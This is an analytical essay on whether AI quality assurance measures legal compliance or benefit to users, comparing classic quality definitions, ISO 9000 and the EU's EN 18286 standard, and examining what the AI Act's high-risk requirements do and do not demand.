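# Legal compliance or user benefit: what AI assurance measures when it measures quality

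## Quality as usefulness and quality as conformity

Assurance means checking a product or an organisation against stated criteria and telling others the result. Safety marks on toys and auditors' reports on software are both examples. Buyers and regulators rely on assurance because they cannot inspect every product themselves. Much of this work is described in terms of "quality", which commonly means either that a product benefits people or that it meets a set of requirements.

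Usefulness and conformity usually go together, since most requirements exist because somebody wanted a safer or more useful product. But a product can have one without the other. A dietary supplement can carry the right label, contain the right dose and do nothing for anyone who takes it. A motorcyclist can be delighted with an exhaust that breaks noise limits and wakes the whole street. Whether an assessor should judge quality by usefulness or by conformity became a practical question for AI with EN 18286, the first harmonised European standard for the EU's AI Act, whose drafters defined quality as meeting regulatory requirements and distinguished this from meeting customers' expectations.

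### Juran, Crosby and Garvin

Management writers had this argument about factories decades earlier. Joseph Juran, an American who advised Japanese manufacturers, defined quality as "fitness for use". According to the trade publication Woodworking Network, this means that a product must fulfil the purpose its consumer has for it. The quality-management site Transition Support notes that a product with flaws still counts as a quality product if it works satisfactorily in use. By the same reasoning, a product that does not serve its purpose fails even if it is flawless. An assessor who follows Juran has to find out who uses the product and for what, and much of that evidence becomes available only after the sale.

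Philip Crosby, a consultant whose book *Quality Is Free* appeared in 1979, preferred to define quality as "conformance to requirements", for a practical reason. In an interview, IndustryWeek's *Philip Crosby*, he complained that people treat quality as a luxury, but "you can't manage with goodness as your definition of quality". Brown (1983) reports the same motive in *Quality management*, writing that people used the word for relative worth, whole value systems and labour relations, and that a business needs a more precise definition to manage quality. Under Crosby's definition, two inspectors with the same drawing and gauge should reach the same verdict. His well-known demand for zero defects also makes more sense if a defect is a departure from a written requirement, because no business can promise that nobody will be disappointed.

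The weak point of defining quality as conformity is the source of the requirements. Crosby spoke of "carefully thought-out" requirements, and UMass Lowell's *Philip B. Crosby*, a summary of his later book *Quality Without Tears*, assigns management the job of setting them. But a company that specifies water-soluble glue for its umbrellas and uses it in every one has conformed perfectly, even though the umbrellas will fail in the rain. Juran's definition would count this as poor quality, but users want different things, so somebody must decide whose use counts.

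Quality Magazine's *Face of Quality* agrees with both men "in the broadest terms" but warns that quality comes in degrees, so judging it only by whether a product falls within its specification limits misreads both men. The warning applies to every certificate, because a product that barely passes receives the same certificate as one that passes easily.

David Garvin, reviewing the literature in 1984 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?*, found more than two camps. He distinguished five approaches:

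- transcendent, from philosophy: quality as an excellence people recognise when they meet it;
- product-based, from economics: quality as the amount of some desirable attribute;
- user-based: quality as what satisfies the user, which is where Juran belongs;
- manufacturing-based: quality as making the thing to specification, which is Crosby's position;
- value-based: quality as performance at an acceptable price.

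Garvin traced the confusion over what quality means to the separate disciplines that studied it. Marketing scholars studied what satisfies buyers, operations scholars studied control of the production line, and each group used its own terms. The confusion carried over into assurance because an auditor can usually inspect a production line more easily than a product's effect on a buyer's life.

### What ISO means by a requirement

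The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, maintains ISO 9000, the reference vocabulary for quality management. The final draft of the 2026 edition, *Quality management*, defines quality as the "degree to which a set of inherent characteristics of an object fulfils requirements". "Inherent" means existing in the object rather than assigned to it.

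On its own, ISO's definition of quality reads like Crosby's. But ISO defines "requirement" much more broadly, as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". For a kettle, the manufacturer states on the box that it holds 1.7 litres, custom implies that the handle should stay cool enough to hold, and electrical safety law makes the insulation obligatory. All of these count towards the kettle's quality. ISO lists statutory requirements, which a legislative body specifies, as one kind of obligatory requirement, so its idea of quality already includes legal compliance. A definition limited to regulatory requirements would cover the insulation but leave out the capacity and the cool handle, unless a law mentioned them.

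According to a note to the draft entry, high customer satisfaction can depend on meeting expectations that are not stated, implied or obligatory. The definition of quality does not cover such expectations.

The older ISO wording was closer to Juran. The 1986 and 1994 versions defined quality as the characteristics that bear on an ability to satisfy "stated or implied needs", and the 2000 version replaced "needs" with "requirements". Transition Support compares the versions and points out that none of them settled whose needs or requirements count. *ISO 9001:2015 A Pocket Guide* describes quality in practice as the standard that the organisation sees fit.

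ISO gave its own answer in the explanatory text of its 2015 edition, which survives in a marked-up comparison with the current one, ISO's *Quality management* (2026). In that text, a product's quality depends on its ability to satisfy customers and on its "intended and unintended impact on relevant interested parties". An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it, but only those whose unmet needs put the organisation's own sustainability at significant risk count as relevant. The motorcyclist's neighbours seem to be interested parties, and they are relevant if they can get the exhaust banned, but they may not be if they only lose sleep.

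### How European product law uses these ideas

A quality management system is the documented set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker carries out the assessment itself or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to do it.

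EU product laws tend to state their requirements in general terms and leave the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This gives firms a known target and inspectors something concrete to check, but it does not settle every legal question. BSI's *Quality management* (2026), the British edition of ISO 9000, includes the usual warning that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

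In standards-based assurance, a legislature that wants some outcome writes requirements, a committee turns the requirements into a standard, and an assessor checks a product or a set of procedures against the standard. Part of what the legislature wanted can be lost at each step.

### Who is supposed to benefit

The term "customer" is often too crude for AI. Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applications. The bank is the customer because it pays the developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider". The bank is also the deployer, meaning the organisation or professional that uses the system. The loan officer who reads the score is the end user. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the system affects, whether or not they chose it or know about it. A score that turns away good applicants along with bad ones might suit the bank well enough and save the loan officer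 time, but prevent the applicant from buying a house. With a consumer chatbot, the customer, the end user and the main affected person are often the same individual.

Satisfaction also needs to be distinguished from benefit, even within one person. User benefit here means a real improvement in the lives or work of the people a system is meant to serve. A patient with a cold who is given antibiotics is often satisfied but gets no benefit, since antibiotics do not act on viruses. A patient sent home with painful exercises for a bad knee may be annoyed but walk better in a month. Satisfaction is far easier to measure, because one can ask users about it, and firms under pressure to show that users are happy will tend to measure it. ISO's 2015 text put a product's "perceived value and benefit to the customer" in a single phrase, as if the two occurred together.

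### Goodhart's law

Legal compliance and customer satisfaction are both stand-ins for something else, which makes them subject to Goodhart's law. The law is usually taken to mean that a measure stops tracking its aim once there is a reward for scoring well on it. It comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which examined the trouble that Britain's monetary authorities had with the system of control they adopted in 1971. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, first presented the paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Central banks had begun to base policy on stable statistical relationships involving the money supply, but those relationships then broke down. This was partly due to the oil shock and high inflation, but the breakdowns looked worst for exactly the measures that officials had picked as targets. Goodhart remarked, as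 a throwaway joke, that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the idea into four mechanisms.

In the *regressional* case, a score equals the true property plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also tends to pick errors that raised them. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a product that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. *Embedded Agency (2019)* uses the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. This effect applies to every inexact measure, but an assessor who knows the size of the error can adjust for it.

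In the *extremal* case, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage. This failure is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

In the *causal* case, somebody acts on the measure, or on one of its causes, without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by changing them in the register without teaching the students anything.

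In the adversarial case, another party with its own aims responds to the measure. In the usual story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", but the example works even if it never happened.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional effect is hardly what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is fair as history, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. The division is still useful for assurance because the problems need different remedies. Repeating a noisy test helps with error, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from reading the test procedure first and designing the product around it, which it can do without breaking a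 rule.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed. Long-tailed distributions, in which very large discrepancies are not vanishingly rare, favour the strong form.

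### Ten units of effort

In one economic model, the same problem arises without error or cheating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its opening example is paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the exam covers. When tasks compete for the same hours, rewarding one discourages effort on the others.

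A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A firm has ten units of effort. It spends *t* units on a property that the assessor tests and the remaining 10 − *t* on one that nobody tests. Returns diminish, so the level of each property is the square root of the effort behind it. Each point of test score earns the firm *r*. Each point of the untested property earns it 1, because some customers notice and come back. The firm therefore maximises

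*r*√*t* + √(10 − *t*).

At the best split, the last scrap of effort earns the same in either use, which gives *t* = 10*r*²/(1 + *r*²).

Users need both properties, so let the benefit to users be √(*t*(10 − *t*)), which is zero if either property is missing.

| Reward for the test (*r*) | Effort on tested property | Effort on untested property | Test score | User benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 4 |
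| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 3 |

Raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 benefits everyone because the test corrects the firm's neglect of the tested property. Raising it further continues to increase the test score, but users benefit less and less. An assessor who sees only the test score sees steady progress throughout the table.

If customers cannot notice the untested property, the firm earns nothing from it, so any reward for the test, however small, leads the firm to move all ten units to the tested property, and users get nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a home renovation in which the contractor's attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure. The best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time.

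Three assumptions limit how far this carries over to product assurance. The first is that the ten units are fixed, but a firm that needs a certificate to sell anything may well hire more people. The second is that the two properties compete for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the case where work on one makes work on the other easier, and a stronger reward for the measured task is a better idea there. For example, a firm that has to document its design for an auditor may find faults that the auditor would never have looked for. The third is that more work on the test always earns more reward, but most conformity assessment is pass or fail. If passing takes eight units, the firm has no reason to put a ninth into the test, so the damage depends heavily on how high the regulator sets the pass mark and on what the test leaves out.

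### Scope gaps, drafting gaps and test gaps

When a compliant product is useless or harmful, it helps to know where in the chain the loss happened. A restaurant subject to food hygiene law illustrates three possibilities.

A **scope gap** is a benefit or harm that the law was never meant to cover. For example, a restaurant with a spotless kitchen may serve dreadful food. The hygiene inspector has not failed, because hygiene law exists to stop people falling ill.

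A **drafting gap** is something the law aims to achieve but that its text or standards leave unstated or leave to the firm. Suppose a law meant to ensure that food is handled safely requires kitchen staff to have "suitable training", but neither the law nor any standard defines "suitable". The owner then decides that ten minutes with a leaflet is enough.

A **test gap** is the difference between passing a test and meeting the requirement behind it. For example, the law requires a restaurant to keep its kitchen clean all year, but if the inspector gives notice of a visit, the staff can pass by scrubbing the kitchen the night before. Most cases of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, involve a gap of this kind. A gap can also arise by luck, when a restaurant that did nothing to prepare happens to be clean on the day of the inspection.

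Closing a test gap requires a better test, such as an unannounced visit, and closing a drafting gap requires more exact wording. Closing a scope gap requires a political decision that the law should cover the matter at all. Sometimes the law should leave the matter alone. For example, few people want the state to grade the taste of their food.

Scope gaps and drafting gaps are the hardest to tell apart, because the distinction depends on what the lawmakers intended, and the aims stated in a law are often far broader than its operative articles. For example, a statute's preamble may state the aim of protecting "health" while its articles regulate only bacteria and leave out nutrition. Whether that is a scope gap or a drafting gap depends on how much weight one gives the preamble.

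## The European AI standard that defines quality as legal compliance

EN 18286, published by CEN and CENELEC, is a European standard for AI providers' quality management systems. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have one and lists what it must cover. The standard turns that list into working procedures. CEN-CENELEC's announcement *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes high-risk AI as posing significant potential harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

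### From request to Official Journal

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. That December, ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, published an international candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. But in May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's commentary on the draft European standard.

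Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) list the mismatches between Article 17 and ISO/IEC 42001 in *EN 18286*, a set of webinar slides from the standards and certification company BSI. Article 17 requires procedures for reporting serious incidents and for dealing with authorities and notified bodies, and they find neither in ISO/IEC 42001. They also point out that the international standard lets an organisation select its controls, the specific measures it uses to manage risks.

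JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, therefore wrote its own standard. The project was approved in October 2024, and the draft was open for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates adoption to 12 July 2026, and *EN 18286* (2026), from SGS, another certification company, announced publication on 22 July.

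Publication alone gave the standard no special legal effect. The European Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Official Journal cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

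An annex to the draft limits the presumption of conformity almost entirely to Article 17 and to Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale. A provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its system is accurate or secure, which other standards address.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about how the European Commission oversees AI standards, as the Commission acknowledged in its reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records the outcome on 27 November, six weeks after the citation. One objection to such standards is that a committee, rather than a parliament, decides what words like "quality" mean in practice.

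### What the definitions leave out

The clauses quoted below come from the October 2025 draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), which the committee changed before publication. The draft's scope covered any organisation that provides AI systems and included "improvement" of the quality management system. The final scope in CEN's catalogue omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations supplying high-risk systems. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), still mentions improving. The BSI slides cite clause numbers missing from the October draft, so the committee evidently rearranged the parts on development and operation.

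The central definition seems unchanged since the October draft. In July 2026 Naderi and his colleagues still described quality under EN 18286 as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. But they give its clause number as 3.1.19, the same as in the draft, so they may have copied the draft's wording. The other definitions may have changed too.

The draft defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". The committee took ISO's definition, added "regulatory" and removed "inherent" and "degree". According to a note, quality in this sense differs from quality in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management systems, where quality includes customers' expectations.

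Removing "degree" from ISO's definition may matter nearly as much as adding "regulatory". ISO's definition allows one legally compliant kettle to be of higher quality than another, unlike the draft's, under which a product either fulfils the requirements or fails to. The draft requires continual improvement only of the management system, and a later clause weakens this to a recommendation.

The draft also narrows the definition of "requirement", from ISO's "stated, generally implied or obligatory" to "stated and obligatory". In its source note, the committee mentions deleting "generally implied", but it also changed "or" to "and", which excludes more. A stated feature, such as the capacity printed on a kettle's box, no longer counts as a requirement unless the manufacturer is obliged to provide it.

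Later definitions build on this one. "AI system requirements" are those "derived from regulatory requirements", and a quality objective is a measurable goal for ensuring that the provider consistently meets regulatory requirements. A company that sells loan-scoring software might aim to halve the number of good applicants its system rejects. Under the draft's definition, this goal would be a quality objective only if it served a legal duty, such as accuracy. Otherwise it would be an ordinary business target, which an auditor of the quality system could ignore.

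The standard does not apply this definition of quality consistently. Its list of what AI system requirements must include ends with "other requirements essential for design and development", which could cover almost anything. A clause on suppliers mentions "user requirements", and one on management reviews mentions improvements related to "interested party requirements". These phrases look like leftovers from standards more focused on customers, but a provider that wanted to treat usefulness as part of quality could rely on them.

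The draft requires providers to write the documentation of their quality management system "for an audience of auditors" and to keep it available to notified bodies and authorities. Providers must also write instructions for use that are clear enough for deployers. The draft requires no equivalent document for the people the AI system affects.

### What the draft does for affected people

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft says that providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, both when they decide what a system is for and when they validate it. A provider could therefore conform without consulting anyone before launch. A non-binding annex describes how to consult them, from mapping vulnerable groups to reporting back on the results. One example calls it "essential" to consult workers about a recruitment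 system, although the clause it illustrates only recommends considering it.

The draft is stricter about feedback after launch. Monitoring "shall" draw on feedback from internal and external sources, including affected persons, and the instructions for use must, where applicable, set out measures that give those people a chance to contribute. Feedback therefore becomes compulsory once a system is already making predictions about people, when changing the design usually costs more.

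The standard defines a complaint more broadly than it defines quality. A complaint is a claim that a system breaks a regulatory requirement "or has caused or is causing harm", so the person complaining need not identify any breach of law. Harm covers damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and can be psychological or economic, according to a note. A borrower who lost a house because of a wrong score could complain on that basis. Mere frustration with the application form probably would not qualify as a complaint, although the provider might record it as feedback.

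The draft also requires the provider to run a risk management system that aims at "a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". Paperwork alone does not meet that duty, which extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Validation is the part of the draft closest to Juran's fitness for use. It checks that the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose, whereas verification checks that the system meets them. The draft's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which might also be validated for human blood serum. An AI provider must complete validation before launch and document "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures" for accepting the results.

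However, the provider decides both the intended purpose and the limits. The draft constrains the choice of purpose by copying the Act's definition, which includes the use described in promotional and sales materials, so a firm cannot safely advertise a more ambitious use than the one it validated. The draft requires limits but does not specify how demanding they must be, which is a drafting gap unless another standard does.

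### The case for defining quality as compliance

Smith writes that this definition surprises people unfamiliar with quality management for regulatory purposes. The definition has a precedent in ISO 13485, the medical device standard. That standard is based on ISO 9001, but RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices* notes that it mainly leaves out the clauses on continuous improvement and customer satisfaction.

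Defining quality as legal compliance makes most sense when the person who pays is not the person at risk. If quality means satisfying the customer, loan-scoring software that suits the bank can be excellent even if it treats applicants badly. Under the legal definition, the applicant's health, safety and rights count whether or not the bank cares about them. As Naderi and colleagues write, "The affected person becomes part of the quality equation." ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in the drafting from the beginning and endorsed the result, which CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes as bringing stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC had helped to write the text, but it would have had good reason to protest if it thought consumers had lost out.

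Legal obligations also have to be verifiable. The draft says that AI system requirements must be complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. An auditor cannot check an implied need until somebody decides what it is, and two auditors may decide differently. When the result of an audit can keep a product off the market, the firm can fairly expect to know the criteria beforehand.

The presumption of conformity is another reason to keep harmonised standards close to the law. If EN 18286 also required customer satisfaction, a provider could fulfil every duty in Article 17 but fail the standard because its customers disliked the user interface. It would then lose the presumption of conformity over a requirement that no legislature had adopted.

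Third, according to Smith, the committee could not let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as picking from a list of controls as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. A firm free to choose might pick whatever is cheapest. The draft still lets firms choose how to comply, but not which obligations to meet. For example, a manufacturer of AI fall detectors may use a technical solution it developed itself, but it must document which essential requirements the solution addresses and produce objective evidence that it meets each one.

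### The case for implied needs

The argument about people who are not customers is sound, but it doesn't justify deleting implied needs, because whose needs count is a separate question from which needs count. The committee could have kept "generally implied" when it added affected persons. A loan applicant gains protection from discrimination, but the definition excludes her reasonable expectation that the form will save her answers.

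Needs often stay implied because they are too obvious to write down. Buyers don't specify in a contract that an umbrella's glue should survive rain. Legislators are even less likely than buyers to list such needs, because they write for many products at once, including some that do not exist yet.

Implied needs can also be audited. A standard could require providers to find out what users and affected people ordinarily expect, write it down and test for it. The auditor would then check the written list and assess whether the research behind it was competent. The draft already relies on this kind of judgement when it requires providers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. No law lists every foreseeable misuse, so an auditor has to judge whether a provider has considered misuse thoroughly enough, and could judge its work on normal use in a similar way.

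The argument from the presumption of conformity is harder to answer, because a standard with legal effect probably should not add duties of its own. But that is a reason to limit what the standard requires, and it doesn't explain why the result is called "quality". "Compliance management system" would have been a more accurate name, although Article 17 already used the term "quality management system".

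The name becomes a problem for products that the Act barely regulates. Naderi and colleagues considered whether a provider of AI that is not high-risk could use EN 18286. They estimated that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of its clauses, another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16%, the regulatory core, would lose their content. Unless the provider clearly declares what it is measuring itself against, they warn, the certified "quality" "collapses toward an empty statement". The percentages are their own judgement, but the problem does not depend on them. If quality means meeting regulatory requirements, a chess tutor that faces almost none has quality almost regardless of how well it teaches.

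A firm can avoid much of this loss by using EN 18286 alongside ISO 9001, and the draft includes a table that matches their clauses. How much is lost then depends on whether buyers keep asking for both standards. Relying on buyers helps the people whose interests they share more than it helps everyone else.

### Exam-monitoring software

Suppose a university buys software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour for a lecturer to review. The university is the customer and the deployer. The students are affected persons, and they usually have no say in which product it buys. The AI Act treats software for detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk, and the duties for such software now start in December 2027.

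In an invented example, students sit 10,000 exams and cheat in 100 of them. The software flags 90 of those 100 exams and 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 495. About 85% of the 585 flags are for exams in which the student did not cheat.

The average also doesn't show differences between groups. Suppose 300 of the honest sittings are by students with a condition that causes involuntary movements. The software flags 75 of these (25%), compared with 420 of the other 9,600 (about 4%).

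| Standard | What the provider would probably measure | What it could miss for the student |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | The university's satisfaction, lecturers' reviewing time, reliability of the service | The 75 false flags, if the university does not notice them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the firm has assessed effects on students and whether its chosen controls work | Whether this product reaches any fixed level of accuracy |
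| EN 18286 | Accuracy against set limits, risks to students' rights, incidents and complaints of harm | Everyday usability, and whether monitoring reduces cheating |

CEN's *Quality management systems* (2026) describes ISO 9001 as aiming at both customer expectations and legal requirements. Lecturers who have to review 585 recordings to find 90 cheats will probably complain, and a provider that wants to keep the contract will try to reduce the false flags. This helps honest students because their interests happen to match the lecturers'. But the provider could also please lecturers with a button that upholds 50 flags at once. Disability discrimination law is also a requirement under ISO 9001, so an auditor could bring up the 75 flags, but the standard has no AI-specific procedure that would lead the provider to look for them.

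ISO/IEC 42001 covers students more directly because it requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals. A conscientious provider would find the disparity through this assessment. The audit, however, examines how the organisation governs AI in general. The provider has considerable freedom to set its own objectives and choose controls, so it could record the risk to disabled students, judge it acceptable and remain certified.

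If the final text of EN 18286 follows the draft on these points, the provider would have to set accuracy requirements for this particular product, test it against documented limits and treat discrimination as a risk to fundamental rights. It would also have to keep monitoring the product after the sale and use students' feedback. Satisfying the university would not excuse the provider from these requirements. EN 18286 is the best of the three standards for the 75 students, although the provider would choose the limits and, as with most high-risk systems, carry out the conformity assessment itself.

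Much would depend on how the provider described the intended purpose. Software meant to "flag when a student looks away from the screen for five seconds" could perform almost perfectly in validation and still produce 495 false accusations. If the provider claimed in its brochure that the software catches cheats, an assessor could insist on validation for that purpose, but would have to read the brochure to know about the claim.

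The standard's definition of quality would probably still leave out some ordinary needs. Students expect the identity check to take three minutes, not twenty, and the exam clock to stop if the provider's server fails. The Act's robustness requirement might cover the server failure, depending on how the provider interpreted it, but a slow identity check is unlikely to break any rule. ISO 9001 would cover both needs if the university asked for them or they counted as implied.

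None of the three standards would oblige the provider to find out whether monitoring reduces cheating, which is the main way an honest student could benefit from it. A researcher could test this by comparing monitored exams with similar unmonitored ones. That would be difficult because successful cheating goes unrecorded, but the researcher could compare how far marks in each group fall when the same students take a supervised test in person. A university might demand such evidence before buying, and ISO 9001 would then require the provider to supply it. The October draft of EN 18286 defines harm, hazard, risk and severity but not benefit, so a provider following it would have to control the risk of false accusations without having to show that the software's benefits justified that risk.

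## What the EU AI Act requires of a high-risk system and what it does not ask

EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so its definition can be no better than those requirements. For high-risk AI, most of them are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. These articles require providers to control many risks, but they leave some decisive judgements to the provider, and none of them requires evidence that a system benefits anyone.

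An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is as a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says people may struggle to find out whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged them in a decision, such as one on an application for a public benefit.

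None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the heavier than expected compliance burden to late standards and late national arrangements. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, part of an online edition of the Act. Both dates are at least a year later than originally planned. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, notes that older high-risk systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

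### The seven requirements

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remainder is acceptable |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias |
| 11, documentation | Record how the system works and how it meets the requirements |
| 12, logs | Make the system record events automatically |
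| 13, information | Give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from all seven requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm and fits one of four descriptions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or improve work that a person has already finished. It may point out departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, without replacing human judgement. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating a file before an official reads it. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exemption.

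The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies and documents its reasons. If authorities later notice that the decision was wrong, they can overrule it, and they can fine a firm that misclassified its product to escape the rules.

Most Annex III systems that remain high-risk also reach the market without an outside inspection. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, checks its technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, and Annex I products follow the procedure in the product law that covers them.

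Providers that assess their own systems may be too lenient, but they have some reason to be honest because they risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The lack of a required performance level is probably a bigger problem than self-assessment. A notified body could catch a provider that failed to reach its own accuracy threshold, but it would struggle to reject the threshold as too low because the law contains no number to compare it with.

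### Performance, appropriate accuracy and acceptable risk

The Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a narrow purpose can make a product look better than it is, as with the exam-monitoring software. It can also hide bias. Suppose a firm sells software to "rank benefit claims by their similarity to past fraud cases". If investigators mostly checked migrants in the past, the software could perform very well under the Act's definition while directing investigators to migrants again.

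The provider's choice of purpose also increasingly affects which rules apply. The 2026 amendments clarify that AI in a regulated product has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI intended solely for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation has no safety function.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". A single figure for all high-risk AI would make no sense, because an error rate that is harmless in sorting exam papers could be disastrous in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission must therefore encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers must declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics they used. A careful buyer can learn a good deal from that declaration, but until a standard or a regulator specifies which metric to use for each purpose, providers can pick one that makes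 their product look good.

Article 9's rule on risk is looser still. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges, so in a self-assessment the provider does. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, written before the final negotiations, called the Commission's original version of this test unworkable. It supported amendments that would have made reasonableness, costs and benefits part of the judgement and given stakeholders more say. The final article does not mention weighing costs against benefits.

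Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A literal reading excludes any harm that no redesign could reduce, so the provider would never have to judge whether that harm was acceptable. A court might well prefer a reading closer to the Act's purpose, but none has had the chance to rule on it. The terms "performance", "appropriate" and "acceptable" also leave gaps in the Act's drafting.

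### Whether any article requires a benefit

The Act's preamble gives AI the "ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", but no article requires a provider to show that people are better off with its system than without it, although four come close.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify risks and take precautions, but not to establish a benefit, so a system that achieved nothing at very little risk would satisfy it. The best argument against this reading rests on the article's use of the word "acceptable". People accept risks in order to gain something. A patient might accept the risks of an operation because she wants to walk again, but she would refuse the same risks for nothing. An authority could therefore tell a provider that ignores benefits that it is not judging acceptability in any ordinary sense.

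Article 15's accuracy requirement rules out some useless products, since a system that is usually wrong rarely helps anyone. But it does not require the provider to compare the system with what it replaces. If caseworkers decide 95% of claims correctly and the software decides 90% correctly, the provider can still call 90% appropriate, even though the agency will make twice as many mistakes as before.

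Article 14 requires a design that lets staff understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override it. Good oversight can make a bad system harmless, because staff learn to ignore the system. But the provider does not have to show that staff make better decisions with the system than on their own.

Article 27 is the requirement that deals most directly with the people a system affects. Before first use, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. They describe how they will use it, how often and on whom, which harms could follow, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify the authority. They don't have to describe benefits or any alternatives they considered. The duty falls on the deployer, after the provider has finished designing the product.

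EU data protection law goes further. Where it requires an impact assessment, the organisation in charge of the data must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Doing this properly means considering whether something less intrusive would work as well. This duty also usually falls on the deployer.

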